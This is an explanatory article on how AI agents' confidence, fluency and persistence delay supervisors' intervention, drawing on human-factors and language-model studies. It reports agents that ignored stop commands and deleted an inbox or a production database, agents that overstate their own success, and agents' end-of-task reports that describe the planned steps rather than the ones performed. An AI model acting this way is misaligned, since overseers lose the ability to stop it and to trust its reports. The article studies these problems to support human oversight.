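# How an AI assistant's confidence and persistence delay human intervention

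## What a person must do to intervene in time

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a mail account, without a person directing each step. Its supervisor is the person responsible for the work while the agent runs, who is often also its user. When the work goes wrong, the supervisor has to intervene by refusing an action, pausing the agent, correcting it, taking over or stopping it. The European Union's AI Act requires this kind of human oversight, and nearly all of that oversight falls to users, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

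During a long session, the supervisor may see little of the agent's work but read many of its reports about that work. If the agent sounds confident and keeps going, the supervisor may therefore wait longer before checking the work closely. Research on this delay draws on decades of work with pilots and control-room operators and, more recently, on studies of language-model agents.

In an invented case, an officer at a housing association asks an agent at 10:00 to merge three years of rent records, work out who is in arrears and send those tenants a letter at 14:30. One of the files lists dates with the day first, but the agent reads them month first, so 3 April becomes 4 March. At 10:25 it logs that it has "normalised" 9,000 dates, and nobody reads the entry. Through the morning it reports that it has merged the records, matched the payments and calculated the arrears, all on schedule. At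 14:00 the officer opens a draft letter and sees a missed payment in a future month. She needs twenty minutes to trace the error to the dates, five to decide that the whole run is unsafe, and ten more to stop the agent and find the separate mail queue it has already filled. She finishes at 14:35, after the letters have gone out.

### The four steps and the intervention window

The officer had to notice that something was wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do, and act. All four steps had to fit within the intervention window, which is the time between the first sign of an error and the point after which stopping no longer prevents the harm. Here the window ran from 10:25 to 14:30, a little over four hours. Noticing took three hours and thirty-five minutes, which left thirty minutes for the other steps, although they required thirty-five.

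Nuclear regulators do similar sums. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a method in 2022, the *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment*, that splits an operator's response to an emergency into detection, understanding, decision-making and action, and adds coordination where several teams take part. The scheme grew out of a review of thousands of papers and reports, NRC's *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (2016). In the 2022 method, the time required is the time for thinking plus the time for carrying out the action. The time available runs from the moment operators receive a cue, such as an alarm, until action is "no longer beneficial". Operators can fail by getting a step wrong, with probability P<sub>c</sub>, or by running out of time, with probability P<sub>t</sub>, and the method combines the two:

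P(failure) = 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>) × (1 − P<sub>t</sub>)

If each probability is 10%, the operators fail 19% of the time. However, a control room has alarms to alert its operators, while the housing officer had one line in a log. With agents, much of the time available to intervene can pass before the supervisor sees anything she would recognise as a cue.

Public records show failures at every step. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 reported incidents by where the interaction between person and system broke down. In 152 of them, an error went unnoticed until it had affected later actions or other people. In 60, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it, and in 42, an attempt to stop the system or hand over to a human did not work. Among the 242 incidents in which the agent led the work, the corresponding counts were 38,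 54 and 17. The incidents come from two public databases, and the counts probably understate unnoticed errors in particular, because nobody can report an error that is never found.

A wrong procedure is hard to notice when it gives a plausible result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the laboratory's tolerance, and the researchers found the error only when they reviewed the procedure.

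To diagnose the problem, the person then has to read what the agents wrote. Passi and Singh cite a trial in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Deciding when to step in is no easier, even for people with no other task. For *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people reviewed the 56 actions in a coding agent's run and marked where someone should intervene. On the first attempt, one of them flagged 53 of the 56 as needing clarification, so the researchers discarded that attempt and rewrote the instructions.

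A person who correctly decides to intervene may still fail at the last step, stopping the agent. In one of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, an alignment director at Meta watched an agent begin to delete her Gmail inbox and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It deleted more than 200 emails before she reached her computer and killed the process. In another, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Even a sceptical supervisor could not get through four steps in that time, so only limits set before the run could have helped. An agent's manner matters when a person has enough time to intervene.

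### Trust, reliance, confidence and calibration

Trust is an attitude, the supervisor's expectation that the agent will do the job, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on the agent's output or leaving it to run. A supervisor may rely on an agent she distrusts because she has no time to check its work. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) call it misuse when people rely on automation inappropriately and disuse when they reject its capabilities, and they add that reliance is often a matter of degree. They argue that trust guides reliance when complexity makes it impractical to understand the automation completely, as it does in a four-hour agent session.

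Confidence can mean the agent's or the supervisor's. The agent shows its confidence through a confidence display, which is any sign of how sure it is, such as a number, a phrase or a tone. The supervisor's confidence is how sure she is that the work is on course, and the agent's display can raise it even when the work hasn't improved.

How much a supervisor should rely on an agent's stated confidence depends on the agent's calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and success, so a well-calibrated agent is right about 80% of the things it says with 80% confidence. Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one. This person has very poor calibration but perfect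 discrimination, because anyone who knows the pattern can pick out every error. An agent that succeeds on 35% of its tasks and states 35% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help its supervisor decide which run to check.

Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) explains that a high score can still mislead, since confidence may look informative only because some tasks are easier than others or some runs are nearly over. A stricter test compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, which is closer to what a supervisor watching a single run needs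 to know.

When a person is choosing what to check, poor discrimination is harder to make up for than inflated confidence. If she learns that an agent's confidence is usually too high, she can mark it all down, but no such correction separates good runs from bad if the agent reports the same confidence for both. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) worked out when a person should switch from her own answer to an AI's. They showed that a less accurate AI with better discrimination can produce better joint decisions than a more accurate one. They then had 110 people judge which colour was most common in a cloud of moving dots, with an AI's advice and confidence on screen. People did better when the AI's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Judging dots is very different from checking a rent ledger, but the logic of the choice carries over.

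### When a check is worth its cost

A supervisor should check or stop the agent when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the agent is off course, L is the loss that stopping now would avert, and c is the cost of stopping. Suppose that at midday the housing officer puts p at 20%. Leave the letters aside and count only rework: if the agent has gone wrong, stopping now would save 100 minutes, and a check takes 10. The expected saving is 20% of 100, or 20 minutes. That is twice the cost, so she should check.

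Then a brisk, confident progress report arrives. She believes that an agent on course is five times as likely to send such a report as one that has gone wrong. By Bayes' rule, she should divide the odds of trouble by five. They were 1 to 4 and are now 1 to 20, which makes p one in 21, or 4.8%. The expected saving drops to 4.8 minutes, less than the time it would take to look, so she goes back to her own work, which is the right choice given her belief about such reports.

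But if the agent writes the same report whether or not it is on course, the report carries no information and p should have stayed at 20%. By not checking, she saves 10 minutes but loses 20 on average. She can make this mistake even if she believes an on-course agent is much less than five times as likely as an off-course one to write the report. A ratio of 2.25 is enough to lower p to c/L, which is 10%, and below that checking is no longer worthwhile.

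L also changes over time. It counts only what stopping would still save, so it shrinks as harm becomes irreversible. With p at 20%, a ten-minute check takes longer than it is expected to save once L falls below 50 minutes, so a supervisor who should have checked at noon may be right not to check at two. The rule also assumes that a check always finds the error if there is one. If a check finds it only half the time, the officer's expected saving falls to 10 minutes, which is no more than the check takes.

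*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026), a study of automated monitoring for coding agents, uses a comparable standard. Under its guidelines, labellers consider what concrete loss an intervention would prevent, compared with letting the agent continue, and whether the agent has already begun to recover by itself.

### Why intervention may come late

The case for thinking that confident, persistent agents delay their supervisors rests on four premises:

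1. People intervene according to their estimate of p.
2. Confidence and fluency in an agent's reports lower that estimate.
3. Confidence and fluency are only weakly tied to success.
4. A persistent agent, one that continues after a sign that it should stop or reconsider, closes the intervention window in the meantime.

If all four hold, intervention comes late or not at all. Each of them can fail.

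People do not always act on an estimate of p. An employer may require hourly checks regardless of anyone's estimate. Complacency (checking an automated system less often than its risks warrant) or automation bias (using a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence) may also keep a supervisor from estimating p at all. Intervention would still come late, but a progress report that expressed less confidence might not make it come sooner.

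The effect of confidence and fluency depends on the reader. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. But someone who has several times seen the same agent report success when its work was broken may ignore its tone.

In measurements so far, an AI agent's confidence during a run barely tracks whether it will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran three leading models of early 2026 on 100 software tasks and asked further copies of each model to estimate the chance of success. For finished work, Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77% against a true rate of 22%, and GPT-5.2-Codex's was 73% against 35%. A supervisor could learn to discount such overconfidence, but estimates made halfway through a run would help her less. Their AUROC, which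 measures how well they separate successes from failures, was 0.51 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.64 for Gemini, so for two of the three models they were close to chance.

An agent's stated confidence can be much more informative at the end of a run than partway through. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models state their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Halfway through, none of the signals the team tested had a mean AUROC above 0.60, but at completion stated confidence reached 0.85. This is partly because agents change direction. On BrowseComp, a test that requires finding obscure facts on the web, 87% of runs switched to a new line of search at least once, so confidence at the halfway point often concerned a line that the agent later dropped. The third premise therefore looks strongest while the agent is still working, when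 stopping it would save the most, and weakest once it has finished.

A model's internal activity may provide better signals. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that measures drawn from this activity predicted success better than the model's output probabilities did in all nine settings tested. A supervisor reading progress reports can't see that activity, but an interface could in principle show her a score based on it.

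There is not always a deadline for intervening. If every action can be undone, an agent's persistence mostly just wastes time. Some agents also drop a bad approach unprompted, as the switches in the BrowseComp runs show, and an agent that pauses to ask a question gives the person time to intervene.

Intervening when nothing is wrong can also waste time. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests AI supervisors that watch other agents live, warns them that intervening may ruin a run that would have ended well, and it penalises them for doing so needlessly. In the 56-action coding run that the three people labelled, for example, the agent struggled for a long stretch in the middle but eventually fixed the bug. If halting a sound run loses the housing officer an extra 15 minutes of progress, and the agent is on course in 80% of cases, the expected loss is 12 minutes on top of the 10 she already counts.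 Stopping the agent now would therefore take 22 minutes on average to save an expected 20. She would still save time on average by reading the log for 10 minutes while the agent keeps working.

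## How stated confidence changes whether people check

A supervisor who reads "All payments matched" must decide whether to open the ledger. The argument that an AI's confidence delays intervention assumes that a confident report makes her think an error is less likely. Experimenters have tested a limited version of this assumption by showing people a question, an AI's answer and some sign of how sure the AI is, then recording whether they accept the answer. The sign usually changes what people do, but whether it helps them depends on how well it separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

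### Numbers, hedges and plain statements

An AI system can express confidence as a number ("80% confident"), as a phrase ("I'm fairly sure" or "I'm not sure, but..."), or by stating its answer without qualification.

People disagree about what a stated confidence level means, even when it is a number. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) points out that one earlier study counted 75% as high confidence and another counted it as medium. Words are even vaguer. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express doubt, reports that "possible" can mean anything from 17% to 89%. People also take "possible" to mean a higher probability when the stakes are higher, as when it refers to deafness rather than insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common.

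Vague phrases can still have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer to a trivia question, depending on its opening words:

| Opening words | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
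| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied on answers introduced with "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" only 4% of the time, although an adviser who was 95% sure could truthfully use those words.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) note in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that language models rarely use such phrases unless prompted to. They add that people rely on plain answers, such as "The answer is...", even more than on emphatic ones. In effect, readers treat an answer without a hedge as certain. The housing agent's log entry, "normalised 9,000 dates", is a plain statement of this kind, so a reader would probably have taken it as certain.

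Rathi and colleagues also tested whether over-reliance on confident wording extends beyond English. They prompted three models from 2024 to answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages and to express confidence or doubt in every answer. When GPT-4o used its most confident phrases, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was wrong 38% of the time in English and 77% in German when it used such phrases. For both Llama models, confidently worded answers were no more accurate than tentative ones.

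The team then recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all fluent in English. Participants saw hard geography questions in both their languages, each with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but the extra hedging protected Japanese speakers less than it otherwise would have, because they relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English.

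Multiplying each reliance rate by the model's error rate gives a rough estimate of the risk that someone will rely on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. For GPT-4o, the risk is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. Both figures combine error rates on exam questions with reliance rates on geography trivia, so neither was observed directly.

### Why confidence persuades

Research on how people take advice from one another suggests why a speaker's wording affects listeners so strongly. People will blame a colleague more for being wrong if she said "I am sure the deadline is tomorrow" than if she said "I think it's tomorrow". Because overclaiming carries this risk, listeners have some reason to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. They do so especially when they have no direct evidence of the speaker's accuracy, according to earlier work that Fregosi and colleagues cite.

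Listeners lose trust in an overconfident speaker only after they discover the mistake. Ulmer and colleagues summarise experiments in which confident speakers persuaded people at first but lost credibility once proved wrong, while speakers who hedged kept more of their listeners' trust.

An agent's supervisor may not discover an error for hours, as in the housing case, and until then she has no reason to trust the agent less because of it. If the agent's confident tone also leads her to check less, she will find fewer errors and have less reason to doubt it. She could ask a colleague how he knew something and watch his face as he answered, but with a language model, as Ulmer and colleagues observe, she can judge the response but not the reasoning or intention behind it.

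### When confidence fits the answer and when it doesn't

Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw a suggestion from an AI system and could change their answer. Each suggestion came with a line stating that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. The researchers scripted the suggestions so that exactly half were right. The suggestions were still useful, since people in a pilot study had solved only about 26% of the puzzles unaided.

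On eight puzzles, the stated confidence matched the accuracy of the advice, high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. On seven it was reversed, and on the remaining five it was medium. The researchers call the matching cases "calibrated", but they varied something closer to discrimination, because people could tell from the labels which advice was good.

Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the adviser's stated confidence matched the accuracy of the advice, but by only 2 points when that confidence was misleading.

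People sometimes abandoned a right answer after seeing wrong advice, and sometimes kept a wrong answer after seeing right advice. The researchers scored each mistake with an index that exceeds 1 when people make the mistake more often than they avoid it. The index for abandoning a right answer was 0.46 when the system was highly confident and 0.14 when it was slightly confident. The index for keeping a wrong answer was 0.53 with high confidence but 5.96 with low confidence. Most people who had the right answer therefore kept it even when the wrong advice was highly confident, but most people who had a wrong answer rejected right advice that came with low confidence. A supervisor who reacted the same way to a hesitant agent would often stop or redo sound work.

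Participants also rated highly confident advice as more useful than slightly confident advice (2.48 versus 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the confidence fitted the advice made much less difference to their ratings (2.21 when it did, 2.09 when it didn't).

Everyone in the experiment saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so the puzzles with fitting confidence may have been ones on which advice was easier to use. Fregosi and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which people sometimes did better when an AI appeared more confident than it was. This is plausible where people reject too much good advice, as they did in the puzzle experiment when the system expressed low confidence.

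### What a hedge does to checking

An earlier experiment looked at hedges in ordinary language. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The other three also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, which were right on four of the eight questions. Of these three groups, one saw only unhedged answers, one saw half the answers hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), and one saw half hedged impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

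When the AI answered without hedging, people agreed with it 81% of the time and got 64% of the questions right. First-person hedges lowered agreement to 75% and raised accuracy to 73%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could have been due to chance. People without AI got 74% right, about the same as those who saw first-person hedges.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges still helped because the AI was wrong half the time and people who saw unhedged answers usually accepted them, so almost anything that made people more cautious would have improved their results. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same hedges would mostly have led people to check correct answers.

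Hedges made people check more often. In the group that saw first-person hedges, participants reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. One participant wrote that when the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time." But hedges restored only a small part of the checking that the AI's answers had displaced. People without AI did their own search for 93% of questions, compared with 19% for those who saw plain answers.

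First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, with a score of 2.91 on a five-point scale against 3.25 for those who saw plain answers. A company that wants people to keep using its product therefore has some reason to leave hedges out.

In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park measured checking directly by logging whether participants clicked a button to view the cited source. Participants clicked it for 70% of answers that began "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. After viewing the source, they adopted 58% of answers whose source was relevant and 16% of those whose source was not. The pilot had only six participants, so it can't establish how large the effect is, but the effect was in the same direction as in the larger experiment.

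### How an AI's confidence changes a person's own

People who work with a confident system may become more confident themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on facts such as age and occupation. Participants made 40 guesses alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 more alone, rating their confidence each time. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged about 80%. Participants were right about 64% of the time.

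People's average confidence in their own guesses moved towards 80% while they worked with the AI. In the last 40 guesses, it moved partway back but stayed closer to 80% than at the start. Their accuracy did not change. The shift was smaller for people who learned after every guess whether they had been right, and by the last round it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

Most participants started out overconfident but less confident than the AI, so as their confidence moved towards the AI's, it moved further from their true accuracy. Their confidence also became a worse guide to their accuracy. In the first round, more confident people were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.17. The correlation fell to 0.06 with the AI and 0.03 afterwards, and neither value differs significantly from zero.

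A third of the participants only watched the AI make the decisions. Their confidence shifted too, and the researchers found no significant difference between them and the people who took part in the decisions. A supervisor might therefore take on an agent's confidence just by reading its output.

That doesn't necessarily mean she would leave the agent running. When the AI acted as an adviser, people whose self-confidence was further from their accuracy followed less of its advice, both correct and wrong. Li and colleagues attribute this to people's inflated confidence in their own answers, which could lead a supervisor to overrule the agent more often.

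But the housing officer has no answer of her own to defend, so her position is closer to that of participants rating their confidence in the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Those ratings were on average 3 percentage points from the AI's mean confidence, compared with 8 points for ratings of their first guesses. The experiment had no group that worked without the AI throughout, so practice might also explain part of the shift in self-confidence.

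### Two advisers with the same error rate

Suppose two advisers each get 20 of every 100 answers wrong and differ only in how confident they sound. One begins every answer with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and the other with "I am certain it's". If listeners respond as they did in *Relying on the Unreliable*, they will look up 96 of every 100 answers from the first adviser but only 4 of every 100 from the second.

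Assume that looking up a wrong answer always reveals the error. The hedger's listener then catches about 19 of the 20 errors but also looks up 77 correct answers. The certain adviser's listener catches about one error and acts on the other 19. Either way, one look-up in five finds an error, which is no better than picking answers at random, because neither adviser tells the listener which answers to check.

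Neither phrase carries any information, so the listener should still assume a 20% chance of error and decide how much to check based on the stakes. If a look-up takes two minutes, checking is worthwhile only when an error would waste more than ten. The hedger's listener will do well if errors waste more time than that, and the certain adviser's listener if they waste less, but both only by luck.

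Now suppose an adviser with the same error rate hedges on only 30 answers, 16 of which are wrong. A listener who looks up just those 30 catches 16 of the 20 errors. She finds an error in more than half of her look-ups, and she does less than a third as many as the constant hedger's listener.

This test supports the premise that confidence lowers people's estimate of trouble, because tone changes how much people check even when it carries no information. But making an agent hedge more won't by itself improve the timing of interventions. Its hedges also have to coincide with its errors, which is difficult for agents that routinely overestimate their own success.

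The effects of a constant tone may also wear off. Advice-taking research suggests that if listeners learn how the answers turned out, an adviser who always sounds certain will lose more credibility after an error than one who always hedges, even with an identical record. Listeners may gradually stop noticing constant hedges. The Japanese results of Rathi and colleagues fit that possibility, since people gave hedges less weight in a language where they are common. But that is a difference between languages, and constant hedging by a single system might not have the same effect.

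### From accepting an answer to changing course

Most of these experiments concern a single finished answer. Fregosi et al. and Kim et al. recorded whether people's final answers matched the AI's, and Rathi et al. recorded whether people would rely on an answer after seeing only its opening words. Li et al. mainly measured confidence, and the participants who watched the AI make decisions could not intervene.

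Kim and colleagues found that people spent an average of 2.23 minutes on a question when the AI's answer carried an impersonal hedge and 1.84 minutes when it didn't, a difference of about 23 seconds. With first-person hedges, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. The extra time people took to finish a question probably reflects more careful checking, but in a running session, an error can do more harm the longer a person takes to intervene.

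*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), an older study, comes closer to supervising work in progress. In it, 30 flight instructors each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an automated aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its confidence, updated continually during the flight.

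Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Reversing a failing response counts as an intervention here because pilots change their response while there is still time to avoid harm. However, none of these studies measured the time from the first sign of an error to an intervention, so it is unclear whether pilots with the updated display also reversed sooner.

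The pilots' display was more useful than a line in a log because its reading could change while they could still act. A similar display might have given the housing officer a cue at 10:25 if the agent's confidence had dropped when it reached the ambiguous dates. But if its confidence had stayed high, the display would only have reassured her more.

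## Fluent explanations and the reports agents write about their own work

When the housing officer checks on her agent at midday, she sees a few tidy sentences it wrote about the rent records, not the records themselves. Even if the agent doesn't claim to be certain, those sentences can reassure her, because people also respond to how easily a text reads and how much it seems to explain.

### What fluency is and when it persuades

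Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in and understands something. It is separate from stated confidence. "Some dates in the second file may be day-first, so a few thousand payments could be in the wrong month" is easy to understand but hedged. "MDY locale heuristic applied, 9,000 rows coerced" expresses no doubt, but most housing officers would struggle to understand it.

People partly treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read, and they were somewhat more likely to judge the legible ones true. The usual explanation is that familiar, coherent statements tend to be easy to process, so ease is a reasonable clue in daily life. It misleads people when it comes from something irrelevant, such as the colour of the type.

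Readers can discount the effect when they notice its cause. Oppenheimer (2006) found that people thought less of an author whose text was hard to read, but not when the print was obviously faint from low toner. The effect also depends on what the reader has at stake. Petty and Cacioppo (1984) gave students either three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam. Students who would never sit the exam found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. Those who might have to sit it responded to the quality of the arguments instead. A supervisor who will answer for the letters is more like the second group, at least while she has time to read closely.

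Making reports harder to read is not a reliable way to make readers more careful. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled 17 experiments and found that an awkward font did not help people avoid mistakes on trick questions, although an early experiment had suggested it did.

### Longer explanations of the same answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested what people learn from an AI's explanations. They showed 301 people 40 questions each, with a language model's answer and explanation for every question, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers chose questions on which the models ranged from very unsure to very sure, so the answers were right 50% to 63% of the time.

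The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers to doubt. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the answers were right.

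In a second experiment, the researchers varied both the confidence and the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, whatever confidence it expressed. But longer explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest version).

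Length is not the same as fluency, since a long text takes more effort to read. Steyvers and colleagues think that people were reading shallowly and using length as a rough sign of quality, much like the students who had nothing at stake. Most participants also knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer would have been right 39% of the time. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the AI's answers on it.

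A supervisor has more at stake than these participants, but if she delegated the work because she lacked the skill or time to do it, she may know just as little about its details.

The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people judged the answers more accurately, but their own choices did not become more accurate, because they had no better answer to replace one they doubted. A supervisor who knows which report to distrust doesn't need a better answer, because she can pause the agent and look.

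Steyvers and colleagues offer two conjectures about why models write such convincing explanations of wrong answers. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has produced an answer, it may continue with whatever text best fits that answer. If the second conjecture is right, an agent's summary that opens with "Done" could likewise tend to continue with reasons to believe the work is done, even when it isn't.

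### Confidence that the reader supplies

People may credit a machine with confidence it never expressed. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) describes seven experiments in which people watched a person or a machine make a series of choices and rated how confident it seemed. In the first, each choice was about which of two squares of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. Participants believed they were watching another person in some rounds and a robot in others, but the researchers generated both sets of choices in the same way, with the same accuracy and speed.

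On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. The gap was similar, 57 to 48, when the researchers removed the pictures and called the machine "a computer algorithm". It was smaller, 63 to 59, when the task was to pick the country with the larger or smaller population. There was no overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

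Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people credit machines with confidence because they expect the machines to be accurate. They first showed people two algorithms, one right 54% of the time and the other 79%. When they then made the two equally accurate, people still rated the previously better one as more confident (59 versus 55). An agent that did well last week may therefore seem more confident today, even if its work has become worse.

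People also judged faster choices to be more confident, slightly more so with the robot than with the person. This is a sensible inference about people, because they slow down when unsure. But an agent that rewrites 9,000 dates in a few seconds would be just as fast if it had misread them.

These ratings measured how sure the machine seemed, not how much people would rely on it. In another experiment, participants made their own choice before receiving advice. When the advice disagreed with them, they switched about 30% of the time, and more often if they thought it came from an algorithm. The algorithm may have had more influence because they expected it to be more accurate, without thinking about its confidence. The machines in these experiments also wrote nothing, and the gap in perceived confidence narrowed as people watched them longer. Still, a supervisor who starts a session with the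 same expectation could read a neutral progress message as a confident one.

### How much of the work a report contains

In an aircraft or a control room, an engineer decides what the display shows, and instruments supply the readings. With an AI agent, the model that did the work also writes the progress messages and the final summary. This summary is the agent's self-report, its account of what it did and whether it succeeded.

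Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' reports about their work with what the agents had done. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with agents on their own projects. A session leaves up to three records: the plan the agent stated, the report it wrote at the end, and a log of its tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command. The surrounding software, not the agent, writes the log. The collection contains 355,942 tool calls.

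The researchers matched each claim in a report to at most one action in the log, then calculated

omission = 1 − (actions matched to a claim ÷ all actions)

Average omission was 0.906, so a report mentioned about one action in eleven. In the median session it mentioned only about one in twenty.

These figures result largely from the length of the reports, so they are less alarming than they sound. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so a report with four claims can cover at most 7% of 59 actions, even if it is a good summary. For example, "Updated all the import statements" can match only one action, even if it describes thirty edits.

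The study's second measure, recoverability, has the same limitation. A language model read each report without the log and listed the types of action it implied. The researchers scored each list from 0 to 1 against the log, and the average was 0.20. But a reader who correctly infers four actions out of 59 scores only 0.13, close to the median of 0.14.

For a supervisor, it matters more whether reports from good and bad sessions differ. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared sessions in which developers later changed or removed the agent's code with sessions in which they did not. After controlling for session and report length, the omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in the sessions that needed correction. That difference is statistically reliable but far too small to notice while reading, so a report that omits a lot is hardly a warning sign.

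A fuller report might not have helped the housing officer either. Her agent logged the step that went wrong, so that action would count as reported under the omission measure. But the entry left out the important detail, that the agent had chosen to read dates with the month first.

### Reports that follow the plan

A report can also describe what the agent meant to do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call this repair, and they measure it by turning the plan, the log and the report into sequences of action types such as "read", "write" and "execute". For each report they calculate

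repair = share of the report's steps found in the plan − share found in the log

where the steps must appear in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file twice but never runs anything, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. A negative score means that the report is closer to what happened.

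Across 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median score was zero, and 39% of sessions scored above zero. The score tended to be higher the more the agent's actions departed from its plan, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports matched the log when agents followed their plans, but were skewed towards the plan when agents abandoned it.

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so any steps the report shares with the plan also appear in the log, and the score cannot be above zero. The score can go higher as the agent drops more of the plan, but the definitions do not force it to. In the sessions that departed furthest from the plan, reports typically did resemble the plan more than the log.

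Agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average, but developers were no more likely to correct the work of agents that departed further from their plans, so departing from a plan was not itself a sign of trouble. The danger is that an agent's report may match the plan when its work did not, leading the supervisor who approved the plan to conclude that the agent followed it.

### Whether the claims are true

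The researchers also tried to measure how many claims in the reports were false, but the measure failed validation. When simple matching rules could not settle whether the log supported a claim, the researchers used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to classify it. They then judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the model's classifications, and agreed with the model only 56% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.185.

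The model found support for 67% of the claims and the human check for 36%. The model accepted 37 claims that the human check rejected, and rejected only seven that the human check accepted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the overall rate of unsupported claims. The 99 claims were not a simple random sample either, so the 36% doesn't show how often agents' claims are true. The failure is still informative, because the model gave the agents too much credit even though it had both the claims and the logs.

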